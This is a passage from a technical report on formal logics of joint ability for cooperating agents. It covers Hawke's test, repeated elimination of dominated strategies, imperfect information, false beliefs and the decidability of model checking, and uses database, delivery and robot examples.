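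Making the goal stricter doesn't always help either. The database agents pass when the goal is safety, fail when it also requires an update, and pass again when it requires agent 1 to make that update. No general rule lets us infer one of these verdicts from another. The only change that is always harmless is replacing a goal with a logically equivalent one.

### What ordinary checks can settle

A few laws connect the new operator to the old one, so an ordinary coalition logic checker can settle some cases. Joint ability implies that a joint plan exists. If either agent can secure the goal alone, the pair has joint ability. Hawke also includes an axiom that gives a quick negative answer:

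If ¬⟨⟨1⟩⟩φ, ¬⟨⟨2⟩⟩φ, ¬⟨⟨1⟩⟩¬φ and ¬⟨⟨2⟩⟩¬φ, then ¬((1, 2))φ.

Two agents lack joint ability if neither can force success alone and neither can force failure alone. The test first discards hopeless actions, but neither agent has any, because neither can force failure. To pass the test, an agent would therefore need an action that succeeds against everything the other could do, and neither has one, because neither can force success.

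The axiom rules out joint ability for the database agents however they reason, since neither can force or prevent exactly one update. The same argument works for whole runs if each agent chooses a complete strategy at the start. For any strategy of agent 1's, agent 2 has one that does the opposite every night and one that does the same every night. So no strategy guarantees success or failure, however many nights the agents have to learn from each other. They may well settle into a good pattern after a lucky start, but they can't guarantee success on the first night.

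These laws cover every case except one, which is when a joint plan exists, neither agent can force success, and at least one agent can force failure. Ordinary checks cannot settle this case. Hawke proves this by comparing the game with one winning combination to a larger game in which each agent has three actions:

| | Agent 2: action 0 | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
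| Agent 1: action 0 | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Agent 1: action 1 | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Agent 1: action 2 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

In both games, the two agents together can force success or failure, and each agent alone can force failure but not success. Coalition logic describes a move only by what each coalition can force, so the same formulas are true at the start of both games. Hawke shows this by constructing a bisimulation, a pairing of the states of the two games. Paired states agree on the basic facts, and if a coalition can force a result from one state, it can force a matching result from the other.

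The agents nevertheless have joint ability in the small game but not in the large one, where two matching solutions remain after they discard action 2. Therefore, no formula of coalition logic is equivalent to ((1, 2))φ, and no set of queries to a coalition logic checker can determine joint ability in general.

The remedy is to use the success table itself. For a single move by two agents, this takes little computation, since the test only goes through the table's entries to find the hopeless actions and then the sure ones. Hawke does not work out how hard it is to check formulas of his logic in general. He shows that his axioms are complete, meaning that they can derive every formula that is true in all two-player games, and that a mechanical procedure can decide whether some game satisfies a given formula.

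### Why a third agent causes trouble

Extending the test to more agents is harder than it looks. Suppose two firms each have to deliver a file within the hour. Each firm's agent can use a private line, which always works, or a public network, which has room for only one file. The network's operator, an outsider, reserves that room for one of the firms at the same moment as the agents choose. A file sent over the network arrives only if the room was reserved for its firm. The goal is for both files to arrive.

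| Choices of agents 1 and 2 | Operator reserves for firm 1 | Operator reserves for firm 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private, private | ✓ | ✓ |
| Public, private | ✓ | ✗ |
| Private, public | ✗ | ✓ |
| Public, public | ✗ | ✗ |

Both agents should use the private line, but the test as it stands gives the wrong answer. Agent 1 cannot discard the public network, because the network works if agent 2 uses the private line and the operator happens to reserve the space for firm 1. The same goes for agent 2. The private line is not a sure choice for either agent, since the other might use the network and lose its own file.

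Hawke uses a three-agent game with these features as a counterexample to the simple extension. He argues that suitably rational agents would succeed. If an agent takes one of its two actions, the outsider can defeat the coalition's plan whatever the partner does. The other action is part of the only joint plan that the outsider cannot defeat, and each agent can rely on its partner to recognize this.

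His tentative repair changes what the agents discard. An agent now discards every action that isn't part of some joint plan that succeeds whatever the outsiders do. In the knowledge version, the announcement becomes "every member considers it possible that the coalition's combined choice guarantees φ":

⟨K̂₁D*ₐ*φ ∧ K̂₂D*ₐ*φ⟩(K₁φ ∨ K₂φ)

Here D*ₐ*φ means that the members' choices together guarantee φ. Both agents now discard the public network and then know that the private line will work. With only two players, the repaired test gives the same results as the original.

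Minimal rationality only rules out actions that are certain to fail, and using the public network isn't certain to fail. A positive verdict from the repaired test therefore also assumes that the agents avoid plans that depend on an outsider's goodwill. For an AI agent, this assumption needs to be checked.

The repair also seems to give the wrong answer if the operator joins the coalition. Agent 1 can then no longer discard the public network, because using it works if agent 2 uses the private line and the operator reserves the space for firm 1. Agent 2 is in the same position, and the operator has no hopeless action either. No agent has a sure action, so the three fail the check that agents 1 and 2 passed without the operator. In Hawke's two-player logic, adding a member to a coalition never removes an ability, and it is hard to see why it should here. Liu and colleagues note that this law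 holds for their own notion with one round of reasoning but can fail with several.

Hawke predicts further surprises in games with more than two players. Until someone resolves them, the safest way to use the test with a larger group is probably to look for an agent that can secure the goal alone, or to narrow the goal until each agent has only one acceptable action.

### Stronger reasoning and partial communication

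The test assumes that agents do very little reasoning, so Liu and colleagues describe Hawke's notion of joint ability as much weaker than one based on repeatedly eliminating dominated choices. Hawke discusses that option and gives a game that fails his test but that agents who avoid dominated choices would solve. Such agents would also solve the delivery problem, even with the operator in the coalition, because the private line succeeds whenever the network does and sometimes when it doesn't. But Hawke warns that stronger assumptions about reasoning make the theory less realistic. For a safety guarantee, modest assumptions make a positive result more dependable because less can go wrong, but a negative result is less conclusive, since more capable agents might still find their parts.

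Hawke also cautions that his logic covers only coalitions whose members can all talk freely or cannot talk at all. In practice, the agents of one firm can often talk to each other but not to those of another firm. He sketches a formula that lists which groups can communicate internally, and he treats each group as a single agent. Two firms with ten agents each would then face the same problem as two agents. But the sketch uses the original rule for discarding actions, so it would give the wrong answer in the delivery example and needs the same repair.

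He leaves one-way communication for later work, although it would be enough for the databases. Agent 1 could announce its choice each evening without needing a reply.

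## Removing inferior choices round by round

Hawke's test assumes only that agents discard actions that are certain to fail. Most agents would be choosier, since an action that could succeed may still be a poor choice. Suppose agent 2 needs a temporary key from agent 1 to start the nightly backup. Agent 1 can send the key at 1, 2 or 3 o'clock, and the key works only at that hour and the next. Agent 2 can try to use it once, also at 1, 2 or 3 o'clock. Each agent fixes its time in advance without seeing the other's choice, and the data are unsafe unless the backup starts.

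| | Agent 2 tries at 1 | Agent 2 tries at 2 | Agent 2 tries at 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 sends at 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Agent 1 sends at 2 | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Agent 1 sends at 3 | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |

The agents fail Hawke's test. Each of the three times works with at least one of the partner's choices, so neither agent discards anything, but none works with all three. If both agents pick at random, they succeed in five cases out of nine. Yet sending at 3 looks like a mistake, because sending at 2 works whenever sending at 3 does and also works if agent 2 tries at 2. Hawke illustrates what his test misses using a game that has the same table but lists the actions in a different order.

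### Weak and strict dominance

One choice weakly dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. It strictly dominates the other choice if it does better in every case. Sending at 2 dominates sending at 3 only weakly, since both work if agent 2 tries at 3. From here on, "dominated" means weakly dominated.

Strict dominance is of little use when agents share a single goal that they either achieve or miss. In that setting, one choice strictly dominates another only if it always succeeds and the other always fails. An agent could therefore discard an action this way only if it already had one that guaranteed success. In the key example, no agent can discard any action this way.

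Weak dominance solves the key example in two rounds:

1. Agent 1 drops sending at 3. Agent 2 drops trying at 1, because trying at 2 works whenever trying at 1 does and also works if agent 1 sends the key at 2.
2. Agent 1 now only has to consider attempts at 2 and 3. Sending at 2 works with both, and sending at 1 works only with the earlier one, so agent 1 drops sending at 1. Agent 2 now only has to consider keys sent at 1 and 2. Trying at 2 works with both, and trying at 3 works only with the later one, so agent 2 drops trying at 3.

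The only remaining combination is for agent 1 to send the key at 2 and agent 2 to use it at 2, which works.

### Joint ability as the result of repeated elimination

Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability* (2007), use this procedure to define what a team can do. Their definition has four parts:

- At level 0, each agent keeps all its strategies.
- Strategy σ′ is as good as σ for an agent if the agent believes that σ′ works with every combination of strategies kept by the others that σ works with. It is better if σ is not also as good as σ′.
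- At each further level, an agent drops every strategy for which it has kept a better one.
- An agent prefers the strategies that it keeps at every level. The team has joint ability if every combination of preferred strategies works.

The last part covers every combination because an agent may end up with several equally good strategies, and nothing determines which one it will use. Ghaderi and colleagues let outsiders keep all their strategies at every level, so the coalition's remaining choices have to work against anything an outsider might do.

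Agents compare strategies according to their own beliefs, which may be false. The definition also works with an incomplete description of those beliefs. If a partial description is enough to prove that the team has joint ability, adding more detail doesn't invalidate the proof. This would suit two firms that disclose only a few facts about their agents.

The definition has two limits when applied to safety. First, a plan "works" if it reaches the goal at some point, so the definition doesn't directly cover a condition that must hold forever. Second, the agents in the worked examples take turns and see each other's actions. Ghaderi and colleagues describe simultaneous actions as harder to handle.

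### Counting the rounds

Liu and colleagues removed both limits in 2020 by building the same idea into an extension of ATL, where agents act simultaneously and goals can include "always safe". An agent's strategy is dominated if the agent has another that works with all of the same strategies of the other agents and at least one more. In each round, only members of A drop their dominated strategies. The formula ((A))ᵏψ is true if every combination of strategies that remains after *k* rounds achieves ψ. They call this property "stage *k* joint ability", and the agents with the key reach it at stage 2. Replacing *k* with ∞ allows unlimited rounds.

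Their version of paper, rock, scissors shows how an outsider affects the number of rounds needed. Player *a* can play rock or scissors, *b* can play paper or scissors, and *c* can play rock or paper. The group wins if *b* does not beat *a* and *c* does not beat *b*. Suppose only *a* and *b* belong to the coalition. In round one, *a* drops rock, because rock wins only when *b* plays scissors and *c* plays paper, and scissors would also win in that case. Player *b* cannot drop either choice yet. In round two, *b* drops scissors, since paper now wins whatever *c* does. If *c* joins the coalition, *a* and *c* both drop rock in round one, and every remaining combination wins, so one round is enough.

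Working through every strategy is rarely necessary, because Liu and colleagues prove three conditions that are each enough for joint ability. They illustrate them with two cars that travel in the same direction on a two-lane road and can keep moving, wait or switch lanes:

- If some member has a sure strategy after *k* rounds, the coalition has joint ability by round *k* + 1. On a clear road, always keeping moving is a sure way for either car to avoid a crash.
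- If a joint plan exists and, after *k* rounds, each member has a strategy that is as good as any of its others, the coalition has joint ability by round *k* + 1. Suppose the goal is for both cars to arrive without crashing. Always keeping moving is no longer sure, since the other car might never arrive, but nothing else ever does better.
- If all members except one have such a strategy after *k* rounds, the coalition has joint ability by round *k* + 2. With obstacles on the road, one car still has a best strategy. The other car needs an extra round to adapt to it.

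They also prove a condition that rules out joint ability. It holds when, at some round, no member has a sure strategy, and any two strategies of the same member either work in exactly the same cases or each work in a case where the other fails. Then no member can drop a strategy, so further rounds change nothing. The two database agents meet this condition when they need exactly one update.

Liu and colleagues also apply the negative condition to a safety property. Two cars approach each other on a four-lane road, each picks a lane at every step, and the goal is that they never crash. Any lane is safe unless the other car picks the same one, so neither car can rule out a lane. This argument is sound, but the model has an error. It counts a crash only if both cars occupy the same position in the same lane. The cars start at positions 1 and 100 and each advances one position per step, so they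 swap positions 50 and 51 and can never crash, which makes the safety guarantee trivially true. Their negative result holds if the cars start an even number of positions apart.

Checking these formulas automatically takes much more computation than the ordinary "always safe" check, because the algorithm compares whole strategies. Even if strategies depend only on the current state, an agent with two actions in each of 50 states has about 10¹⁵ of them. The 2020 algorithm takes time exponential in the size of the model. Liu, Liang and Liu show in *Epistemic JAADL* (2023) that, for a related logic, polynomial memory is enough if the formula fixes the number of rounds, although the running time may still be exponential. They also remark that joint ability, where it exists, often appears after a few rounds, but they don't measure how often. For all but small systems, looking for one member with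 a sure strategy is probably more practical, because finding one settles the question.

### How the result relates to Hawke's test

With two agents and no outsiders, any pair that passes Hawke's test also succeeds after one round of dropping dominated choices. Suppose agent 1 has an action α that works with everything agent 2 has left after discarding its hopeless actions, which are those that work with none of agent 1's actions. Then α works in every case where any of agent 1's actions works, so agent 1 keeps only the actions that work in the same cases as α. Agent 2 drops its hopeless actions because at least one of its other actions can succeed and therefore dominates them. Everything agent 1 keeps then works with everything agent 2 keeps. The converse is false, as the key example shows.

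The 2020 paper's summary of Hawke's test, repeated in the 2023 paper, requires every remaining combination to succeed. Hawke's own definition requires only that one agent has a sure action. Liu and colleagues prove that the two requirements are equivalent when agents have dropped every dominated strategy they can. If one of an agent's remaining strategies is sure, all of them must be, because it would have dominated any that were not. But the requirements can differ if agents discard only hopeless actions, as in the database game with safety as the only goal.

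The two approaches can give different answers when outsiders can interfere. Suppose two agents must use the same channel. Channel A always works, while channel B works unless an outsider jams it. Hawke's repaired test gives a positive answer, since only channel A belongs to a plan that the outsider cannot defeat. Dominance gives a negative answer at every round, because B does better than A if the partner uses B and nobody jams it. I think the positive answer is more useful, as sensible agents would surely pick channel A. But a designer who relies on it should give both agents a rule against plans that an outsider can defeat.

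### What each round assumes about the other agents

In round one, an agent needs to understand the table and avoid dominated choices, but it doesn't have to predict its partner's reasoning. Round two relies on the partner having completed round one, so the agent must know that its partner understands the table and avoids dominated choices. In round three, it must also know that the partner knows the same about it, and each further round adds another layer. A guarantee that takes two rounds therefore needs much less than common knowledge, but it still requires each agent to be right about how the other reasons.

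The next table shows how many of the remaining combinations succeed in the key example if the agents complete different numbers of rounds.

| | Agent 2: no rounds | Agent 2: one round | Agent 2: two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1: no rounds | 5 of 9 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
| Agent 1: one round | 4 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Agent 1: two rounds | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

If both agents stop after one round, the only combination that still fails is sending at 1 and trying at 3. The guarantee holds if both complete at least one round and at least one of them completes two. A second round doesn't help if the other agent completes none, so even a very capable agent cannot make up for a partner that doesn't reason at all.

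The number of rounds can grow with the number of options. With eight possible hours, the agents need seven rounds, which leave agent 1 sending at 4 and agent 2 trying at 5. If they choose at random from all eight hours, they succeed in 15 cases out of 64, and after one round they succeed in 13 out of 49. So two agents that each skip obviously inferior choices may be far from safe if they complete fewer rounds than the guarantee requires.

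If there is no last hour, the procedure removes everything. Agent 2 drops trying at 1, then agent 1 drops sending at 1, then agent 2 drops trying at 2, and so on forever. Liu and colleagues use an infinite table of this form to show why their definition must also require that a working joint plan remains. Otherwise, the pair would count as successful because no combination was left to fail. The agents therefore have no joint ability, although infinitely many of their plans work. Setting a deadline would give them joint ability, even though it only removes options.

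### A reason that can disappear

Repeated weak dominance has another problem that more rounds do not solve. In round two of the key example, agent 1 drops sending at 1 because agent 2 might try at 3, but agent 2 drops trying at 3 in the same round. If agent 1 works this out and becomes certain that agent 2 will try at 2, sending at 1 works as well as sending at 2, so agent 1 no longer has a reason to avoid it. By similar reasoning, agent 2 no longer has a reason to avoid trying at 3. If both return to the choices they dropped, agent 1 sends the key at 1, agent 2 tries at 3, and the backup fails.

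A strictly dominated choice does worse than some alternative against everything the other agents might do, so it still does worse after later rounds narrow their options, and the grounds for rejecting it remain. A weakly dominated choice may do worse in only one case, and a later round can rule that case out. Witzel, Apt and Zvesper (2018), in *Distributed iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies*, explain that this is why common knowledge of rationality justifies repeated elimination by strict dominance but not by weak dominance, even in finite games with two players.

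This matters for joint ability because agents with a shared pass-or-fail goal have to rely on weak dominance. A positive result therefore requires more than the agents being rational and knowing this about each other. They must also keep to the choices that the procedure leaves, even after they become certain what their partner will do. One simple precaution would be for each agent to stop reasoning and act as soon as it has an action that works with every choice its partner has left. Both agents have such an action after round one (sending at 2 for agent 1, trying at 2 for agent 2), so if they stop there they never reach the step where their reasons disappear.

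### Whether the order of elimination matters

In both definitions, all members drop their dominated choices at the same time. If the agents take turns instead, different choices may remain. Suppose agent 1 goes first and drops sending the key at 3 o'clock. Agent 2 then compares its options against keys sent at 1 and 2, and drops both 1 and 3. Agent 1 can now send at either 1 or 2, because agent 2's attempt at 2 works with both. If agent 2 goes first, agent 1 can send only at 2, and agent 2 can try at either 2 or 3.

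Every combination that remains succeeds in both cases. More generally, when agents share a pass-or-fail goal and have finitely many strategies, the order of removal cannot change whether they have joint ability. If one choice works in every case where another does, that stays true after the agents drop further choices. So a dominated choice either stays dominated or becomes tied with a choice that remains. If the agents remove the dominating choice first, whatever dominated that choice takes its place. Tied choices lead to the same result in every remaining combination, so keeping an extra one cannot introduce a failure. The argument depends on the shared goal, because if agents have different payoffs, choices that tie for one agent may give another agent different payoffs.

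However, both agents must use the same order of elimination. If each assumes that it goes first, agent 1 may send the key at 1 and agent 2 may try at 3, which is again the combination that fails, even though either order would have worked if both agents had used it. Two firms that rely on this reasoning should therefore specify the procedure as well as the goal. Simultaneous rounds are a natural choice because they treat both agents alike.

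### When only some agents exchange messages

So far, every agent has known the whole table. Witzel and colleagues study agents that each start out knowing only their own preferences and learn about the others' through messages. The agents send truthful messages to fixed groups, and everything sent to a group becomes common knowledge within it.

In one of their examples, three agents each choose between an old and a new file format. Agent 1 prefers the new format whatever the others do. Agent 2 wants to match agent 1, and agent 3 wants to match agent 2. If all three share their preferences in one group, agent 1 drops the old format first, then agent 2, then agent 3.

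If the agents can only exchange messages in pairs, agent 3 can no longer rule out the old format, even after every agent has told every other agent its preferences. Agent 3 learns from agent 1 that it will use the new format, and from agent 2 that it wants to match agent 1. But agent 3 doesn't learn that agent 2 has heard from agent 1, so as far as agent 3 knows, agent 2 might still choose the old format.

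Witzel and colleagues give a general procedure for finding which choices the agents can eliminate. For each group, it repeatedly eliminates inferior choices using only the preferences that members have shared within that group. Each agent then combines the results from all its groups and makes one last elimination of its own. An agent in two groups may therefore eliminate a choice when no other agent can predict that it will. Witzel and colleagues prove that this procedure matches what the agents can know, given the messages sent. More communication never leaves the agents with more choices, and sharing all preferences in one group leaves the fewest.

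Their results cover only strict dominance, and they explain why the results don't extend to weak dominance. So the procedure cannot establish joint ability for agents with a shared pass-or-fail goal. But agent 3's problem would affect any method with several rounds, since each round after the first depends on what the other agents have already worked out. The problem also depends on the rule that agents may report only their own preferences. If agent 2 could forward agent 1's message, or announce that it would use the new format, agent 3 would know what to do. For agents from several firms, a single channel that all of them read would also solve the problem, but separate private channels between each pair might not.

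## Checking what each agent knows about the situation

The tests so far have mostly relied on coalition members knowing the current state, but real agents often see only part of it. Suppose either database copy may crash in the afternoon, but never both on the same day, and each agent can see only its own copy's status. A crashed copy stays offline all night while its agent repairs it, and the repair counts as that night's update.

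| State at nightfall | What a safe and useful night requires |
| --- | --- |
| Both copies up | Exactly one agent updates |
| Copy 1 crashed | Agent 2 stays online |
| Copy 2 crashed | Agent 1 stays online |

A planner who could see the whole state and direct both agents every night would always succeed, but no set of instructions written in advance can do the same. An agent whose own copy is up can't tell whether the other copy has crashed, so the agent has to stay online in case it has. If both copies are up, both agents stay online and no update gets done.

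### Strategies that an agent can follow

A uniform strategy prescribes the same action in all situations that the agent cannot tell apart. To define this, we add to the model a relation ~*ₐ* between states for each agent *a*, where *v* ~*ₐ* *v*′ means that *v* and *v*′ look the same to *a*. If the agent remembers everything it has observed (perfect recall), two histories look the same to it when they have the same length and their corresponding states look the same. A strategy σ is uniform if σ(*h*) = σ(*h*′) whenever the histories *h* and *h*′ look the same to the agent.

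Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) point out in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that dropping the uniformity condition gives back ordinary ATL. The "always safe" check in ordinary ATL therefore also counts plans that no agent could carry out. In the crash example, the check passes, but it fails when restricted to uniform strategies.

A one-way status report solves this by letting agent 1 see both copies. Agent 2 can then stay online whenever its copy is up, and agent 1 can update unless copy 2 has crashed. This joint plan is uniform and works in all three states.

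### Knowing that a plan works and knowing which plan works

Uniformity is necessary for a guarantee but not sufficient. *On Joint Ability in the Presence of Sensing* (Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance) retells Robert Moore's example of a safe that jams if anyone dials a wrong combination. An agent that doesn't know the combination knows that some plan would open the safe, since one of the possible combinations must be right. But it cannot open the safe, because it doesn't know which plan that is. It gains the ability if the combination is written on a piece of paper it can pick up and read.

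Logicians call the first kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the second *de re*. The difference is in the order of two symbols, where K means "the agent knows that" and ∃σ means "there is a strategy σ such that":

- K∃σ (σ works): the agent knows that some strategy works.
- ∃σK (σ works): there is a particular strategy that the agent knows to work.

*Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) explains that a strategy is effective in practice only if the agent has *de re* knowledge, meaning it knows which specific strategy will work. An agent that doesn't know a safe's combination can still follow the uniform strategy "always dial 42", which opens the safe if the combination happens to be 42. The definition that Berthon and colleagues use covers only runs from the actual state, so in that case it would count the agent as able to open the safe, even though the agent could only do so by luck.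 A safety check should therefore require the plan to work from every state that the agents consider possible. Only some logics require this, so anyone using a checker needs to find out whether its logic does.

### How an action can reveal a hidden fact

An agent's behaviour can give a teammate information it lacks. Ghaderi and colleagues (2007) show this with two agents, P and Q, and a fact F that neither can change. P acts first, and Q sees what P did before acting. Each either does action A or does something else. Success depends only on whether F is true and whether P and Q each do A, so there are eight possible cases and 2⁸ = 256 possible goals.

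Four of these goals illustrate the pattern. In each, P knows whether F is true, and Q doesn't but knows that P does.

| Goal | If F is true | If F is false | Joint ability? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | P does A, Q doesn't | P does A, Q doesn't | Yes |
| 2 | P does A, Q doesn't | Q does A, P doesn't | Yes |
| 3 | Q doesn't do A | Q does A | No |
| 4 | Q doesn't do A | Anything except P doing A and Q not doing it | Yes |

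Goal 1 doesn't depend on F, so the agents would succeed even if one of them were wrong about it.

Goal 2 requires P to act differently depending on F. P knows what to do, and Q can work out F from P's action and then do the opposite. The agents have no code or prior agreement, but Q can still infer F because the goal leaves P only one acceptable action in each case.

Goal 3 places the same requirement on Q but leaves P free. P could do A exactly when F is true, in which case Q should do the opposite of P, or exactly when F is false, in which case Q should copy P. Both joint plans work, but Q doesn't know which one P is following, so Q can't infer from P's action whether F is true. Ghaderi and colleagues prove that the pair lacks joint ability for this goal whenever Q has no belief about whether F is true.

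Goal 4 is looser still, and the agents succeed again. If F is false, P doesn't do A, because not doing A guarantees success. So if Q sees P do A, it can conclude that F is true and should not do A. If P doesn't do A, Q is also safe not doing A, because that works whether F is true or false. Q therefore never does A, and every remaining combination succeeds. As the goals loosen from goal 2 to goal 4, the verdict goes from yes to no and back to yes, which is another case of the lost monotonicity.

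Firms could use this when they write goals for their agents. Suppose only agent 1 can test a software patch, and agent 2 must install the patch only if it is sound. If the goal also requires agent 1 to install the patch first if and only if it is sound, agent 2 can copy what it sees. Without that requirement, agent 2 may have no way to tell whether the patch is sound.

However, Q's belief about P must be right in its details. Suppose that F is true and P knows it, but Q believes that F is false and that P knows this. Q is then correct that P knows whether F is true, but for the wrong reason. Under goal 2, P does A, which Q had ruled out. Q hasn't worked out how to respond to A, so Q may also do A, in which case the pair fails. Ghaderi and colleagues restore the result by requiring Q to have knowledge, or at least no false belief about what P believes.

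### When extra knowledge gets in the way

The paper on sensing extends this to agents that can gather information while they act. A safe has two locks, A and B, each with a button for 0 and a button for 1. The agents must press the correct button on lock A and then the correct one on lock B, and any other press sets off an alarm. An agent can also use a turn to read a lock's code, but only that agent learns it. The two agents, P and Q, take turns, starting with P, and must open the safe in exactly four steps.

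If P can only read and press lock A and Q can only read and press lock B, they have joint ability. P reads, Q reads, P presses and Q presses. This works even if neither can see what the other does, and whatever else they know about the codes or each other. If the reader for lock A is broken and P doesn't know its code, they lack joint ability even if Q knows both codes, because Q can't press lock A.

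The result changes if both agents can use both locks and their actions are private. Suppose that both agents know, and know that they both know, that Q has both codes and P has neither. The agents now have two good joint plans. They can share the work as before, or P can keep reading while Q presses both buttons. If P follows the first plan and Q follows the second, both press lock A and the alarm goes off. Neither agent has a reason to drop its part of either plan, so Ghaderi and colleagues conclude that the agents cannot coordinate. If Q had known neither code, only the first plan would have been possible without guessing. Giving an agent more information and wider permissions can therefore remove a guarantee, so the check is worth repeating whenever an agent gains either.

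The verdict can also depend on how agents compare their options when they are unsure of the state. In the crash example with a one-way status report, agent 2 should stay online, because updating is a disaster if copy 1 has crashed. But under the rule in both papers, agents compare options separately in each possible state. Updating is the better choice if both copies are up and agent 1 stays online, so agent 2 keeps it as an option and the pair fails the test. The sensing paper mentions an alternative rule, under which agents compare options by whether they believe each will work. Agent 2 would then drop updating, since it can never be confident that updating will work, and agent 1 could rely on that. The second rule seems better suited to safety, but designers would have to make sure that the agents follow it.

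### Agents with false beliefs

An agent can lack knowledge because it is unsure, as in the cases so far, or because it is certain but wrong. Liu and colleagues built their 2023 logic to cover the second case. Its agents compare strategies by their own beliefs, as in the 2007 definition.

In one example, two robots push a carriage around a circular track from opposite sides. The carriage can be at position 0, 1 or 2, and at each step each robot either pushes or waits. If both push or both wait, the carriage stays where it is. If only one pushes, the carriage moves one position in the direction that robot pushes. The goal is for the carriage to be at position 1 after the next step.

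| Carriage is at | Both push | Only robot 1 pushes | Only robot 2 pushes | Both wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 1 | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| 2 | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |

Suppose the carriage is at position 0 and both robots know it. Waiting never works for robot 1 and pushing never works for robot 2, so each drops its failing option. After one round, the only remaining combination is that robot 1 pushes and robot 2 waits, which succeeds.

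Now suppose that robot 1 mistakes position 0 for position 2, and robot 2 mistakes it for position 1. At position 2, robot 1 would have to wait, so it drops pushing. At position 1, the robots would have to do the same thing as each other, so robot 2 cannot drop either option, and further rounds change nothing. Robot 1 will wait and robot 2 may do either, and both combinations fail at position 0. (The paper's text says at one point that robot 1 keeps "push", but its success tables and its record of the elimination give "wait". The robots lack joint ability either way, but with "push" they would still have had a chance.)

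Checking only for uniform strategies would miss this failure, because "robot 1 always pushes and robot 2 always waits" is a uniform joint plan that succeeds from the actual position. Robot 1 correctly believes that some joint plan would work but is wrong about which one.

### Believing in an ability that the group lacks

Agents may not know when they are unable to coordinate, so they may not stop and ask for help. For example, if both robots mistake position 0 for position 2, robot 1 rules out pushing, robot 2 rules out waiting, and each expects the carriage to move from position 2 to position 1. Each believes that they have joint ability, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. But the carriage is actually at position 0, and robot 2 pushes it to position 2.

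These robots would not benefit from talking to each other, because each would confirm the other's mistake. They need an independent reading of the position. Two database agents that rely on the same outdated status page would have the same problem. The guarantee therefore requires common knowledge of the state, which must be true. A shared belief can be false even if each agent believes that the others hold it, believes that the others believe this too, and so on.

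Liu and colleagues give a different example, based on goal 3 above, in which two agents both wrongly believe they have joint ability. However, one row of the example's success table contradicts the goal. With that row corrected, the second agent eliminates nothing and doesn't believe the pair can succeed. Only the first agent is then wrong, because it thinks its partner knows the fact.

False beliefs also weaken the shortcuts for establishing joint ability. When the state is known, finding one member with a sure strategy is enough. The 2007 paper proves that this is not enough when the state is hidden, because the agent may not realise that the strategy is sure and may use another one. Liu and colleagues repair the shortcut by requiring that a strategy be sure exactly when the agent believes it is.

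They also claim that a coalition has joint ability whenever one member has a strategy it believes will succeed whatever the others do. This is wrong if the belief can be false. For example, an agent certain that a safe's combination is 42 has such a strategy, but the strategy fails if the combination is 17. The corresponding theorem in the 2007 paper is correct because it establishes only that the agent believes the team has joint ability.

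### What a checker can decide

Hidden state makes even the first check, whether a safe joint plan exists, much harder to automate. *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) summarises the worst cases for ATL:

| | Strategies use only the current observation | Strategies use everything observed so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents see the full state | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
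| Agents have private observations | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | Undecidable |

Undecidable means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every model, however long it runs. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) gives a formal proof of the result in its title, which others had cited for years based on unpublished work. The proof applies to exactly the kind of question in this report's main example, since it needs only one outsider, the goal "always ok" and two coalition members who each observe a single yes-or-no fact.

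The proof turns any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a game that the two members can keep safe forever if and only if the machine never halts. At each stage, the possible histories represent the cells of the machine's tape. Each member must act the same way in histories that look the same to it, so an action forced on it in one cell carries over towards the neighbouring cell. The members therefore have to reproduce the machine's computation step by step, and any wrong move leads to an error state. An algorithm that could always decide whether the members can keep such a game safe could also decide whether any program halts, which no algorithm can do.

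The problem becomes decidable if strategies are memoryless, meaning that they use only the current observation. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the usual method, which guesses a uniform strategy for the coalition, deletes every transition the strategy rules out, and checks that all remaining runs meet the goal. The problem is then in Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could also call on a solver for NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. For two firms, this means that checking a proposed plan takes fairly little computation, and most of the difficulty lies in finding one.

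Repeatedly deleting unsafe states does not work when agents cannot observe each other. The procedure chooses a joint action for each state separately, so in the crash example it might require agent 1 to update when both copies are up and to stay online when copy 2 has crashed, although agent 1 cannot tell these states apart. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that the problem is hard in both theory and practice, partly for this reason.

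An agent that reads a code needs to remember it, which a memoryless strategy doesn't allow. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013) shows that allowing memory up to a fixed limit keeps the problem in the same complexity class. If the memory must be finite but has no fixed limit, the problem is undecidable again. A fixed limit is a reasonable assumption because real agents have limited memory, but if no plan works within that limit, a plan with slightly more memory still might.

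These results give the complexity of checking relative to the size of a full list of the model's states. Engineers usually describe a system by its variables and rules instead, and a short description of this kind can represent an enormous number of states. Earlier work claimed that checking memoryless strategies is then NEXP-complete, which would put it among the hardest problems that a machine able to guess can solve in exponential time. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) re-examines that claim.

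The 2023 algorithms of Liu and colleagues check joint ability with memoryless strategies in exponential time (EXPTIME), or in polynomial memory (PSPACE) if the formula fixes the number of rounds. Both are upper bounds, so faster algorithms may exist.

### Restrictions that make the problem decidable

Several restrictions make it decidable whether a joint plan exists, even when agents remember everything. Berthon and colleagues discuss ordered and shared information. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (2022) also lists broadcasting systems, where actions are public.

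| Restriction | What it would mean for the two firms |
| --- | --- |
| Ordered information | Agent 1 sees everything that agent 2 sees, and perhaps more |
| Shared information | Both agents see the same logs and status reports |
| Public actions | Both agents see every action once it has been taken |

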